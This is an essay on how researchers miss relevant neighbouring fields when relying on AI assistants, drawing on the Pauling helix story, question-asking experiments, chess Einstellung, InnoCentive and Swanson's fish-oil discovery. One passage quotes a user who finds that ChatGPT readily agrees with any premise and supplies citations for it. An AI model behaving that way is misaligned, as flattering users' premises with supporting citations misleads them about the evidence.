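# Unknown unknowns when researchers rely on AI assistants for breadth

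## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

An AI assistant is a language-model system that answers questions, searches for literature and summarises it. A researcher who uses one can put off learning a subject until the need arises and then get a tolerable introduction in a few minutes. The assistant can provide this for almost any field, but only if somebody asks. In an online discussion of whether language models make general knowledge less valuable, one participant asked how a person can draw on a model's knowledge of X without knowing that X exists. The same participant complained that stopping to consult a model derails a train of thought, and concluded that people are better off using a model to build broad knowledge than to replace it.

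Ignorance is usually divided into two kinds. A known unknown is something a person knows they do not know, and so can ask about. An unknown unknown is a relevant fact, method or field that a person does not know exists. They cannot ask about it directly, but a general question such as "what am I missing?" may reveal it. The unknown unknowns of most interest to researchers lie in neighbouring fields, meaning research areas outside their own that hold results or methods relevant to their problem.

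Descriptions of chatbots can easily leave out unknown unknowns by starting with a person who already has a question. For example, Cunningham (2025), in *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs*, builds an economic model around a person who encounters a question, does not know the answer, and expects that it exists somewhere in public. He uses the model to predict who will adopt chatbots and how far they will reduce differences in knowledge between people.

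The economist Israel Kirzner, writing about how entrepreneurs notice profits that everyone else has missed, distinguished successful search from discovery. Search produces information that the searcher knew was missing, so the searcher can weigh the effort of looking against the likely value of finding it. Discovery involves the surprise of realising that one had overlooked something that was available all along. People can't weigh the effort of curing an ignorance they are unaware of. A tool that makes search easier should therefore lead people to resolve more of their known unknowns, but it could either increase or reduce the number of unknown unknowns they discover. More searches give people more chances to stumble on something, but may also take up time in which they would have read around the subject and stumbled on more.

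### The story about Linus Pauling

The argument came with an anecdote. Pauling set closed-book exams for first-year chemistry at the California Institute of Technology, and his students asked why they should memorise Boltzmann's constant when they could look it up. He supposedly told them that anything you have to look up is worthless for creative thinking, and gave an example from his own work. In the mid-1930s, on a train from London to Oxford, he read an article in *Nature* which argued that nobody could ever deduce the three-dimensional structure of proteins. He remembered from college that the peptide bond in the protein backbone is rigid and flat, and saw that the article was wrong. He began doodling, and by the time he reached Oxford he had worked out the alpha helix, the coil into which many stretches of protein fold. *Nature* published it a year later, and it won him the 1954 Nobel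 Prize in Chemistry.

Most of this does not hold up when checked. Hargittai and Hargittai, in *Structural helix*, confirm that Pauling knew in the 1930s that the peptide bond was flat or nearly so, but he knew it from the measured shapes of small molecules and from the theory of resonance. He used that fact in the late 1930s to try to work out the structure of the protein chain, and failed. He decided he needed better measurements of the building blocks, started a programme to get them, turned to other work during the war, and came back to the chain in 1948 while on sabbatical in Oxford. (A memoir from the International Union of Crystallography, IUCr's *Linus Pauling (1901-1994)*, includes an eyewitness account of his arrival there in late 1947.) By Pauling's own account, as UC Davis retells it, he was in bed with a bad cold, drawing chemical structures on paper and twisting the paper to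 imitate the bonds. History of Information, a reference site, dates this to early spring 1948. The papers came out in 1950 and 1951, in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The Nobel committee honoured his work on the chemical bond and its use in explaining complex structures, which covers much more than the helix.

The anecdote has the wrong place and journal, and its date is off by more than a decade. The documented version is better evidence for the value of memory. According to Hargittai and Hargittai, a mathematics course that Pauling had taken from Harry Bateman 25 years earlier started him on the problem in 1948. He had learned there that the most general operation carrying an asymmetric object onto an equivalent copy of itself is a rotation about an axis combined with a shift along it, and that repeating the operation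 produces a helix. Pauling treated all the amino acids in the chain as equivalent, kept each peptide group flat, turned every link by the same amount, and looked for a coil in which the hydrogen bonds could form. Around the same time, the crystallographers Lawrence Bragg, John Kendrew and Max Perutz published about twenty candidate structures. None was correct, and none used the flatness of the peptide bond, which a structural chemist could easily have told them about.

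If Pauling had asked what shape results from joining identical asymmetric units in the same way over and over, any competent source, including an AI assistant, would have answered "a helix". The physicist Horace Crane reached the same answer with matchboxes, after wartime work on assembly lines. The lecture Pauling remembered from Bateman's course was valuable because it let him see his protein as a case of that question. But he had remembered both the lecture and the flat bond throughout his failed attempt in the 1930s, so having the facts in memory was not enough. He was also unusual. The biographical memoir *Linus Carl Pauling* credits him with a "prodigious memory" and with seeing where the problems lay in the border regions between many fields. His case shows how remembered knowledge can work, but not how often it does for other people.

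Pauling's general views do fit the moral of the tale. In a 1955 talk, *The Genesis of Ideas*, which does not mention the helix, he attributed much scientific progress to subconscious work, sometimes over years, on problems that a person cares about. He also suggested that perhaps "the most significant new ideas in science involve the recognition of new problems." If he was right about the subconscious, it can work only with what is already in a person's head, not with facts that are only in a library or a language model.

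### How much must one know in order to ask?

The worry predates chatbots; the neuroscientist Eve Marder raised it in 2017 about students with phones. In *Living Science* she describes asking a class whether they had studied a certain topic the year before. Eighty students shook their heads, but she later learned from another professor that they had answered exam questions on it. They saw no reason to retain what a phone could find for them. Marder objected that someone who has forgotten most of a subject will not know what to search for. She was concerned about connections between distant fields, which she thought nobody could make from forgotten material.

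Matuschak (2024) makes a similar point about the moves a person can imagine making in *What's worth learning if we have AGI?*. His example is a cook whose AI cookbook suggests steamed fennel. On a cold evening the cook might prefer to braise it, but will only think of that if they understand braising as a general technique rather than a step in a few particular recipes. The writer Venkatesh Rao goes further in *Strange Knowledgeability*, arguing that the more there is to know, the more a person needs to know, since "what you know shapes what you can see."

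These arguments do not establish how much knowledge is enough. To ask about X, a researcher needs to know only that X exists and roughly what it is for, which is much less than knowing X. Someone who has forgotten the contents of a statistics course but remembers that it had a chapter on survival curves can get the rest from an assistant in ten minutes. On this reading, the arguments support a shallow acquaintance with many fields and give little support to traditional mastery. But recognising one's own problem as an instance of X may take more than knowing the name, as Pauling's decade of failure suggests. Matuschak is unsure on this point. He writes that a cell biologist must know enough to ask meaningful questions, and perhaps meeting that requirement alone takes most of the usual syllabus.

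### The opposite view: models as polymaths

The economist Robin Hanson sees an opportunity in the same situation. In *The Promise of Polymath LLMs* (2026), he describes a career spent applying the tools of one field to the problems of another. A person who knows N fields can look for connections between N(N−1)/2 pairs of them, or 10 pairs for five fields and 190 for twenty, so each new field adds more pairs than the last. Few people plan their careers this way. Hanson thinks they find it hard to believe that other fields contain much knowledge. He also blames academic habit, because the organisers of a meeting on the overlap of two fields will invite the most prestigious people from each and pass over those who specialise in the overlap. As a result, he argues, beliefs in distant fields contradict one another and nobody notices. Language models contain a good deal of almost every field. Hanson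 proposes that they repeatedly take a pair of distant fields, check whether what they contain about the two conflicts, and replace any conflicting beliefs with a consistent view.

He allowed that models might not reason well enough for this yet. A reader replied that models were already connecting distant ideas, at least within one field. The reader's example came from mathematics, where an OpenAI model had just disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A different objection in the same discussion seems harder to answer. Most people who carry an idea from field A into field B carry the public version of it, without the conditions that experts in A keep in mind when they apply it. An assistant that explains A to an outsider in five paragraphs could easily make this problem worse.

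The reader who came closest to describing ordinary research wrote about the friction of following up a hunch. Often a person has expertise in A, a slight understanding of B, and a hunch that the two belong together. Pursuing it used to require mastering B or finding somebody who knew both, but now a person can discuss it with a model. There is little reason to doubt that this is a large gain. It is a gain on known unknowns, though, because the person has the hunch before consulting the model.

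Hanson's own proposal avoids the original objection because the model, not the user, picks the pairs. The task is even smaller for someone with a single problem, who needs only the N−1 pairs that include their own field. With 200 fields, that means 199 checks, which a model can do easily but a person would find tedious. Someone still has to start those checks, and a researcher who types a question into an assistant has not asked for them. Whether the assistant offers any of them depends on how its developers built it and what it has learned about the user. One of Hanson's readers reported that ChatGPT, which had information about his interests, proposed connections between fields without his asking.

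### Four places where a neighbouring field drops out

"Not noticing a neighbouring field" can refer to several different problems, and a hypothetical project helps distinguish them. Suppose a patient safety researcher has collected 400 reports of medication errors from a hospital and sorted them into 60 kinds. Twenty kinds appear only once, and ten appear twice. She wants to know what the hospital should guard against.

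The researcher needs a method that ecologists use to estimate how many insect species their traps have missed. If many species turn up only once, there are probably many more that have not turned up at all. A standard estimate, which the statistician Anne Chao published in 1984, squares the number of species seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice. For the hospital, this gives 20² / (2 × 10) = 20. If the reports behave roughly like a random sample, at least 20 further kinds of error are probably occurring that nobody has reported. The researcher has never heard of this method, and although her assistant could explain it well, there are four points at which she can still miss it.

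1. No question occurs to her. She takes the 60 kinds as the full list, and asks the assistant to help her rank them by severity and tidy the prose. It does both. Experiments suggest that beginners are especially exposed here, since they ask fewer questions when material is hard.

2. She has a question but words it in the terms of her own field. She suspects that the list is incomplete and asks how to deal with under-reporting of incidents. The assistant returns the literature on under-reporting, which concerns blame, workload and badly designed forms. Ecologists write about "species richness" and "singletons", and neither phrase is anywhere near her query.

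3. The answer stays within the question. She asks how to put a margin of error on the share of reports that falls under each kind, and gets a correct formula. The counts are there in the conversation, including the twenty kinds seen once. A statistician looking over her shoulder would have remarked on them. The assistant answers what she asked.

4. She feels informed and stops. This time the assistant gives a clear page on incident reporting, and its last line mentions that ecologists estimate unseen species from similar counts. By then she has the pleasant sense of having understood the matter, and she closes the window.

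Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. Better wording doesn't help a researcher who has no question to ask. A system that generates questions on the user's behalf, as a few research systems now do, would help her. Adding information the user didn't request will help with narrow answers, but it also makes replies longer, so a reader who is already satisfied has more text to skip.

### Worse than what?

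Whether an assistant makes a researcher less likely to notice relevant work in neighbouring fields depends on what it is compared with. A search engine also needs a query and would have failed the patient-safety researcher in the same way at the first two points, though a page of mixed results might have included a stray ecology paper. Library browsing is well regarded for serendipity, which means finding something valuable that one was not looking for and recognising its value, but libraries shelve books by subject, so a book on hospital safety stands beside other books on hospitals, and the ecology section may be on another floor. A conversation with a colleague is a much stronger alternative, because a colleague who happens to know about insects can hear a loose description of the problem and suggest that insect researchers study the same thing.

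Marder and Rao compare using an assistant with years of study, which is awkward because the two take such different amounts of time. An hour with an assistant should be more useful than an hour with a textbook for most purposes. Their worry is fairer as one about long-term effects. A researcher who can always ask later may study less now, and ten years on will have fewer subjects in mind to ask about. A test lasting an afternoon cannot detect that effect. The effect could also be the opposite, if people use assistants as tutors and end up knowing something about more fields than they otherwise would.

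Users' reports are also mixed. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes Ben Stolovitz, who treats language models as "secondary librarians" that reliably find articles and papers his first searches miss. They widen his view compared with those searches alone. But Stolovitz distrusts them because, in his experience, ChatGPT readily agrees with any premise and supplies citations for it, whereas a good human librarian might question it.

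### Measuring how close two texts are

To test whether research has become broader or narrower, researchers need to measure the distance between subjects, and they commonly use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually hundreds or thousands of them, that a computer model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. We can picture each list as an arrow from a common starting point. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way. It is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. For example, (3, 1) and (6, 2) point in the same direction and score 1, while (3, 1) and (−1, 3) are at right angles and score 0. For real texts, a score near 1 means close in meaning and a score near 0 means unrelated. Many search tools turn the query into an embedding and return the documents that score highest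 against it. The score measures similarity of meaning, not usefulness, so a paper on counting beetles could score low against a question about medication errors and still contain the formula that answers it.

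## Who asks questions: an experiment with novices and trained learners

*To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough* (Miyake and Norman, 1978) is a much-cited attempt to test how much a person must know about a subject before they can ask about it. The work began at a research seminar on computer techniques, which was meant for beginners. The beginners asked little, and the experienced programmers asked so much that they took over the discussion. Miyake and Norman suspected that people who know almost nothing about a subject ask few questions because they have no framework to fit a new explanation into, and so cannot tell what is missing from it, while people who know the subject well ask few because they have no gaps left to fill. They expected a graph of questions against knowledge to look like an upside-down U, with its peak further to the right when the material is harder.

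Naomi Miyake was a graduate student at the time, and Norman recalled in *In memory of Naomi Miyake* (2015) that the idea and the work were hers. She recruited 60 psychology undergraduates who knew nothing about computers or text editors. Half of them first spent 25 to 50 minutes learning three commands for printing, deleting and adding lines in an editor called ED. Then all 60 read a manual for a different editor, NED, on 30 index cards with a sentence or two on each, and said aloud every question and thought they had. The experimenter never replied, so that everyone had the same information.

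The experiment used two manuals. The easy one avoided technical language, began with concrete examples and taught five commands. The hard one was written for experienced readers, began with abstract concepts and taught seven commands and three special characters. Each combination of training and manual had fifteen students. Their questions included "Is NED a person?" and "What does NED stand for?"

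Miyake and Norman wanted to correct for some students being more talkative than others. Before the manual, each student read a deliberately obscure explanation of Owari, an African board game, and asked questions about it in the same way. Twelve students who recognised the game were replaced. Since none of the remaining students knew the game, differences in how many questions they asked presumably reflected how readily they spoke up. Each extra question about the game was associated with about 1.7 extra questions about the manual, so Miyake and Norman divided each student's count for the manual by 1.7 times their count for the game. A student who asked 5 questions about Owari and 17 about the manual would score 17 / (1.7 × 5) = 2.

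| Group | Mean questions about the game | Mean questions about the manual (standard deviation) | Mean adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, easy manual | 4.7 | 20.9 (11.9) | 2.8 |
| Trained, easy manual | 4.9 | 6.5 (4.5) | 0.9 |
| Novice, hard manual | 7.2 | 16.2 (10.1) | 1.5 |
| Trained, hard manual | 5.5 | 19.1 (10.1) | 2.2 |

As predicted, novices asked more questions than trained students with the easy manual and fewer with the hard one.

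### How much the counts can bear

The evidence is stronger for the easy manual than for the hard one. On the easy manual, novices asked about three times as many questions as trained students, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. On the hard manual, trained students asked only 2.9 more questions on average than novices, while individuals in both groups typically differed from their group's mean by about ten. With 15 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of 2.9 or more roughly 40% of the time.

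The trained students' lead on the hard manual becomes statistically significant only after the correction for talkativeness. The novices who got the hard manual happened to be the most talkative group, with 7.2 questions about the game against 5.5 for the trained students. Going by the factor of 1.7, they should have asked about 2.9 more questions about the manual than the trained students, but they asked 2.9 fewer. Correcting for this is reasonable, but division lowers talkative students' scores slightly too much. The line Miyake and Norman fitted to their data starts at 6.2 questions, not zero, so a student exactly on the line scores 1.7 after five questions about the game but 1.5 after seven.

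They point out that their main result, the reversal between the two manuals, survives without any correction. But that is largely because trained students had so little to ask about the easy manual, and people unsurprisingly stop asking about what they already know. The more interesting claim is that novices ask few questions when the material is too hard for them. Their raw counts fell from 20.9 questions to 16.2, again a small change relative to the spread, and they were still asking about every second card. Norman joked in his memoir of Miyake that anyone who has read the paper's title has no need to read the paper, but the data are a good deal weaker than the title suggests.

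Later research mostly found the opposite. Van der Meij (1994), in *Student Questioning*, reported that in nine out of ten studies people with less prior knowledge asked more questions, and he regretted that researchers still widely cited the inverted U. The two findings could be compatible if most of those studies used material that beginners could mostly follow, because the studies would then have covered only the part of the curve where questions decrease as knowledge grows. Still, it is not an established fact that beginners stay silent.

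The number of questions may be the wrong thing to measure. Van der Meij and two students once gave a class exercises similar to ones the pupils had got 95% right three days earlier. He expected somewhat fewer requests for information but got almost twice as many. The best predictor of how much a pupil asked was how much that pupil usually asked. In another experiment, reported in *Question asking*, ten- and eleven-year-olds worked out the meanings of words and could ask for help. When they had to produce their own questions, pupils with little prior knowledge asked fewer specific questions and more global ones. This seems closer to what matters for research, because a person needs some knowledge of a subject to ask whether a particular assumption holds, and without it can only ask general questions.

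### What this suggests about explanations from an assistant

Novices asked more questions about the easy manual than about the hard one, nearly twice as many after the correction for talkativeness. If that result carries over, an AI assistant's explanation should produce more questions when it is pitched at the reader's level. This counts against the common worry that an easy explanation leaves the reader with nothing to ask. An assistant can also rewrite an explanation at a different level on request, and it answers questions, whereas Miyake's experimenter stayed silent. Each answer may give the reader enough knowledge to ask another question.

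Assistants may also remove a social obstacle to asking questions. Graesser and Person, who studied the questions students ask their tutors, wrote that students have trouble identifying gaps in their own knowledge unless they know the subject well. Students also censor themselves, since a bad question can look foolish or annoy a busy teacher. Asking a chatbot avoids that embarrassment, which should help a researcher who wants to ask something elementary about a field in which their colleagues are experts, but not one who hasn't noticed the gap in their knowledge.

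The trained students' behaviour is less encouraging. After less than an hour on a different editor, they asked only 6.5 questions about the easy manual. They knew some of the material, but people may decide whether to ask based on how much they think they know. In *The role of prior knowledge and curiosity in learning*, Wade and Kidd (2019) asked people trivia questions and found that their curiosity followed what they thought they knew more closely than what they actually knew. If an explanation made readers overestimate their understanding, as searching the web can, they might ask fewer questions.

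The larger difficulty is that Miyake's students were asking about the text in front of them. Miyake and Norman did not separately count questions about material the manual left out. The novices who asked the most questions were reading the easy manual, which taught five commands, while the hard one taught seven commands and three special characters. They could ask what a command did once a card had mentioned it, but the cards gave no sign of the commands they omitted. For a researcher, the missing commands correspond to neighbouring fields. An assistant that simplifies well could prompt many questions about the topics it mentions without revealing the fields it omits.

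Plato's *Meno* raises the puzzle of how people can inquire into what they don't know, since they don't know what to look for. *The Knowledge Norm for Inquiry* (Willard-Kyle, 2023) defends a milder requirement, that a person should wonder about a question only if they know it has a true answer. A detective, for example, should not ask who committed the murder before knowing that there was one. People can break this rule about when it is proper to ask, but it identifies knowledge that the patient safety researcher lacks. She might easily suppose that nobody can say how many kinds of error her hospital has failed to record, and therefore never ask.

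### Recognising what kind of problem it is

People can usually ask about a subject nobody has mentioned only if they see that their own problem belongs to it. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, studied how people make this judgment within one field. They asked eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 textbook mechanics problems into groups according to how they would solve them. The participants could not use pencil and paper.

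Both groups averaged about eight and a half piles, and both could repeat their sorting almost exactly. The undergraduates grouped problems that contained the same objects, such as a merry-go-round and a rotating disk, or blocks on inclined planes. The doctoral students put together problems that looked nothing alike because the same law solved them, such as the conservation of energy or Newton's second law. The two groups used 20 distinct categories between them and shared only five. The doctoral students also took longer, at 45 seconds a problem compared with 30, which suggests that they were doing more than recognising a familiar picture.

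Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems in which they varied the objects and the laws separately. In one pair, the problems differed only in the final question. A student who had taken one mechanics course sorted the problems by their objects. He labelled two problems "conservation of energy" because their stories were about energy, although the main principle in each was the conservation of momentum. A physics professor's piles matched the researchers' own analysis for all but one problem. A fourth-year physics student's sorting was between these two: he sorted partly by law, but split the problems about forces by their objects. Each level of training is represented by only one person, so these results illustrate the earlier result more than they confirm it.

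People can only describe a problem to an assistant in terms of what they notice about it. The undergraduates would have asked about disks and ramps. The patient safety researcher asks about incidents and hospitals, not about counts of categories. An assistant may still identify the underlying problem, since its training data included the mechanics textbook and the ecology papers. It is more likely to do so if the user supplies the structure, or at least the raw counts.

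More expertise in her own field would probably not have helped her. The doctoral students could see conservation of energy behind a spring because they had spent years applying the laws of mechanics to problems. Those years would not have taught them to see a trapped beetle in a medication error. Pauling's theorem about helices also came from outside chemistry.

### When a good answer hides a better one

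Expertise also brings familiar answers to mind at once, which can keep experts from finding better ones. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *Inflexibility of Experts*, measured it in chess players, whose ratings allow unusually exact comparisons of skill. They showed strong players a position and asked for the shortest way to win, with no time limit. The players could win in five moves with the smothered mate, a famous sequence that every serious player learns, or in three with a less familiar mate.

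All the grandmasters found the shorter mate, as did half of the International Masters, the next rank down, and 18% of the Masters. None of the Candidate Masters found it, although even this lowest group was three standard deviations above the average rated player. When Bilalić and colleagues moved one piece so that the smothered mate no longer worked, everyone who had missed the shorter mate found it.

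To measure how much seeing the familiar mate had hurt the stronger players, they also gave weaker players the altered position, which lacked that mate. It was solved by 63% of players two standard deviations above average, 13% of those one standard deviation above, and none of those of average strength. So International Masters who could see the familiar mate did about as well as players three standard deviations weaker who could not, a gap in skill at which the weaker player would almost never win a game.

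All the players saw the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Those who failed searched for eight or nine seconds before giving up, while the grandmasters succeeded after about seven, so laziness does not explain the failures. In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) recorded players' eye movements during the search. The players reported that they were looking for a better solution, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the one they already had. Other experts underestimated this effect. Twelve of them, shown both solutions, guessed on average that 59% of Candidate Masters would find the shorter one, and one objected that "No Master would miss" it.

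The effect has limits. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, also tested positions in which the familiar move was a blunder, and all the experts and most of the novices avoided it. Experts are therefore most at risk when their usual method works fairly well, because they see no sign of a problem. This is common in research. A standard analysis of the 400 incident reports would give correct percentages and a publishable paper, and nothing in the results would show that an estimate of unseen errors was missing.

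An assistant that promptly supplies the standard method could put its user in the same position as the Candidate Masters. None of these experiments tested that, but they do suggest a remedy. Removing the familiar solution freed the players, and a researcher can imitate this by asking how to approach the problem if the usual method were unavailable. The remedy may work slowly. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić and colleagues report that players who had already seen the smothered mate took 78 seconds to solve the altered position, while similar players who had not seen it took 37 seconds.

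### Outsiders who solved the problem

If insiders' usual methods hold them back, outsiders should sometimes succeed where insiders have failed. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009) checked this in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, using data from InnoCentive, a company that grew out of the drug maker Eli Lilly. Firms used InnoCentive to post scientific problems with a cash prize, mostly after their own laboratories had tried and failed to solve them, sometimes for years. Anyone could enter. The study covered 166 problems from 26 firms, and InnoCentive had sent these problems to as many as 80,000 registered scientists. In all, 993 people submitted solutions, and the firms judged 49 of the problems solved.

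Jeppesen and Lakhani asked entrants how far the problem lay from their own expertise, on a scale from 1 (inside it) to 7 (outside it). Each step outwards raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. This estimate is shaky because it rests on 320 complete replies, only 39 of them from winners, and the lower end of its margin of error is close to zero. The sample of problems also favours outsiders, because the firms' own specialists had already solved the problems their methods could handle and had no reason to post them. That bias makes the sample more relevant to researchers who are stuck, since they too have usually tried the methods of their own field first.

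About 72% of the winners said that their solution drew partly or wholly on one that they or others had already developed. It seems that the answer often already existed and someone had to connect it to the right problem. Once Jeppesen and Lakhani allowed for distance and gender, people who listed fewer scientific interests were somewhat more likely to win. That result is weak too, but it fits poorly with Hanson's hopes for people who know many fields. It would be consistent with winners being specialists from other fields who know one method thoroughly and recognise a use for it.

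The firms published the problem, and thousands of scientists checked it against what they knew. Nobody at the firms had to know which field to ask, whereas a query to a search engine or an assistant usually depends on the user's idea of where the answer might lie.

*Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023) provides evidence on a much larger scale. Shi and Evans trained a statistical model on nearly 20 million biomedical papers to predict which topics and which cited journals would appear together, and scored each paper by how unlikely its combinations were under the model. They also measured how far each paper was from its authors' earlier work, by comparing the journal it appeared in with the journals its authors had published in before. The papers furthest from their authors' earlier work were 3.5 times as likely as a random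 paper to be among the most cited 10% of their year, so roughly a third of them were. Papers by authors with varied careers, or by teams from several fields, showed smaller increases.

Shi and Evans had data only on published papers, so their results do not mean that a scientist who enters a distant field has a one in three chance of a hit. An outsider's paper probably has to be unusually good to get past reviewers who don't know its authors. Shi and Evans say their data do not show that entering a distant field causes success. In patents, where examiners do not enforce the boundaries between fields, distance made no significant difference.

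The successful travellers applied an approach they knew well to someone else's problem. A researcher who consults an assistant usually tries instead to solve a familiar problem with an approach from a field they barely know. They must first find out that the approach exists, and then apply it without the travellers' years of practice.

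## Fish oil and Raynaud's disease: a connection nobody had looked for

From the mid-1980s Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, worked on how researchers could find out that a field they don't read contains useful knowledge. He was a mathematician by background, not a physician, according to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, but in 1986 he published a hypothesis about Raynaud's disease that he had pieced together from other people's articles. In Raynaud's, small blood vessels, mostly in the fingers and toes, clamp shut in the cold.

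Articles on Raynaud's reported that patients tended to have thick blood, stiff red cells and platelets that clumped easily. Articles on diet reported that eicosapentaenoic acid, a fatty acid in fish oil, made blood thinner, red cells more flexible and platelets less likely to clump. Swanson reasoned that if those features of the blood help to bring on Raynaud's attacks, fish oil might reduce them. In *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (1987), he compared 25 articles on fish oil with 34 on Raynaud's and found no citations or other bibliographic clues that would lead a reader from one group to the other.

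This reasoning can't show that fish oil works. Thick blood could accompany the disease without causing it, or fish oil could thin the blood too little to matter. Ten years later, Swanson and Smalheiser wrote in their review *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1996) that the point was only to draw attention to an association that might be worth investigating.

Doctors at Albany Medical College tested the connection in a double-blind trial, giving 32 patients either 12 capsules of fish oil a day or olive oil as a placebo. In a letter to an information science journal, Swanson quoted their preliminary conclusion from April 1988 that fish oil "may improve tolerance to cold exposure and delay the onset of vasospasm", the clamping of the vessels. He and Smalheiser later called this a successful prediction. His university's obituary, UChicago News' *Don R. Swanson, information science pioneer, 1924-2012*,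 went further and said that the trial had validated the treatment, but 32 patients in two groups is a small sample for that conclusion.

It is also unclear whether the doctors got the idea from Swanson. The full report, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), bases the trial on evidence that these fatty acids improve how blood vessels respond to a shortage of blood, "among other effects". That is not quite his argument, and a trial with results by April 1988 must have started fairly soon after his article, if not before it. Perhaps the connection was less overlooked than the usual story implies, although Swanson had found nobody who had published it.

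Accounts of how Swanson found the link differ too. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later discovery tool, describes a search that began with Raynaud's alone and led him to reports of thick blood, then to articles about blood that did not mention Raynaud's, and from there to fish oil. But *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* states that he did not work outwards from the disease in this way. In the first version, fish oil was an unknown unknown until the search turned it up, whereas in the second he already had both subjects in mind and needed only to find what connected them.

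### Undiscovered public knowledge

Swanson called what he had found "undiscovered public knowledge". Two literatures contain it if together they imply something that neither implies alone, and if neither cites the other and no other article cites both. Swanson and Smalheiser conceded that a reader might have made the connection privately, but they studied the printed record because nobody can check what every scientist has thought of.

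Such knowledge can take forms other than an unnoticed remedy. *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* (Davies, 1989) also lists the hidden refutation, where evidence against a hypothesis has been published but its supporters have not seen it. This could be the most valuable form for a researcher about to spend two years on that hypothesis.

Swanson's search method uses three letters. C is the problem, A is a possible cause or remedy, and B is whatever links them. For Raynaud's (C), one B is blood viscosity and A is fish oil. An open search starts from C alone:

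1. Collect the literature on C and list the features it mentions. These are the Bs.
2. Search for each B in articles that do not mention C, and list what affects it. These are the As.
3. Discard every A that the literature already connects with C.
4. Read the articles behind the remaining candidates and judge whether the chain makes sense.

A closed search starts from a suspected pair, A and C, and looks for Bs that would explain a connection. Swanson and Smalheiser wrote a program called Arrowsmith to help with both kinds of search. For a closed search, it took the titles of articles on A and on C from MEDLINE, a medical database that then held eight million records. It listed the words that appeared in both sets, leaving out about 5,000 uninformative ones, and displayed the matching titles together. A person still had to read them, and Swanson and Smalheiser thought that recognising a meaningful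 link took a lot of expertise in the subject.

By 1996 Swanson and Smalheiser had seven examples. The second, from 1988, linked magnesium deficiency to migraine through eleven indirect connections, and more than twelve research groups later reported either low magnesium in migraine patients or some benefit from supplements. Another example involved the anti-inflammatory drug indomethacin, which researchers already had evidence might protect against Alzheimer's disease. They found an apparently unreported indirect link suggesting that the drug could worsen patients' thinking. Researchers can therefore overlook an important connection even between two subjects already known to be related.

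The method works only if both literatures use the same word for B, which is a weakness when the fields are further apart. Researchers on fish oil and on Raynaud's all work in medicine and write "blood viscosity". The method would not have helped the patient safety researcher, because her colleagues and the ecologists use different words.

### The number of candidates

Swanson and Smalheiser observed that as science grows, specialties split, so they increase in number more than in size. The possible connections between them increase much faster, as with Hanson's pairs of fields, and A-B-C chains multiply in a similar way. If a disease has 30 known features and the literature links each feature to 100 substances, there are up to 3,000 chains from the disease to a substance. Adding one more step with 100 options raises the maximum to 300,000. Most of these chains will be useless, since a great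 many things affect the blood a little.

*Extending the mutual information measure* includes a test of how well a computer could pick out Swanson's discoveries among many candidates. Its method ranked everything linked to Raynaud's through intermediate terms by the number of those terms. Fish oil came 1,025th, and magnesium came 166th on the list for migraine. A more elaborate statistical score placed both lower, at 1,512th and 458th. The lists included known connections, so not every item above fish oil was a rival hypothesis. Even so, a doctor who started at the top of the first list and spent an hour on each entry would have needed about six months of full-time work to reach fish oil.

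So generating the right candidate is easy, but someone also needs a reason to investigate that one rather than the others. A user faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale when a language model proposes forty neighbouring fields for a problem.

### Chance and recognition

Horace Walpole coined the word "serendipity" in 1754 for discoveries made "by accidents and sagacity". According to a review by Heinze (2005), the sociologists Robert Merton and Elinor Barber finished their history of the word, *The Travels and Adventures of Serendipity*, in 1958 but left it unpublished until an Italian translation appeared in 2002. Later usage has often left out the sagacity. Serendipity requires sagacity as well as accident, because a researcher can come across a useful fact and fail to see its use.

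Luck can also help in several ways. Yaqub (2018), in *Serendipity*, began with Merton's archives and sorted the examples into four types:

- Walpolian: researchers look for one thing and discover another.
- Mertonian: they solve the problem they set out to solve, but by a route they did not expect.
- Bushian: research with no particular target solves a problem that somebody already has.
- Stephanian: research with no particular target produces an answer to a problem that arises only later.

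A researcher who hopes to find the answer to a problem in a neighbouring field is looking for the Mertonian type. They can make a lucky find more likely by describing the problem to many people, as the firms on InnoCentive did. The Walpolian type is harder to get from an AI assistant because the user would have to welcome an answer to a different question.

It is hard to say how often chance matters. Campanario (1996) examined 205 commentaries by scientists on their own highly cited papers and found that 17 (about 8%) reported some luck. The true share may be higher, since people tend to tidy up the history of their successes.

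A recent case separates the encounter from the recognition unusually well. It comes from *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), a collection of mostly successful case studies by 14 authors, half of whom worked at OpenAI. One author, the mathematician Nikita Zhivotovskiy, had proved a theorem with colleagues about representing a large set of options by a short list. Each option has d scores, and higher is better. For every option in the set, the list must contain an entry with at least 1/32 of that option's score on every measure. They proved that for convex sets, which have no dents or holes, the list never needs more than 2^(8d) entries. They had wanted this result for a problem in statistics and did not know where else it might apply.

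Zhivotovskiy gave GPT-5 the theorem, which was not yet public, and asked for similar known results in different areas, such as geometry and statistics. After eight minutes, the model pointed to a 2000 paper by Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis on multi-objective optimisation, a field the prompt had not named. The field studies choices that involve several goals at once, and its researchers use almost the same kind of short list, which they call an approximate Pareto set.

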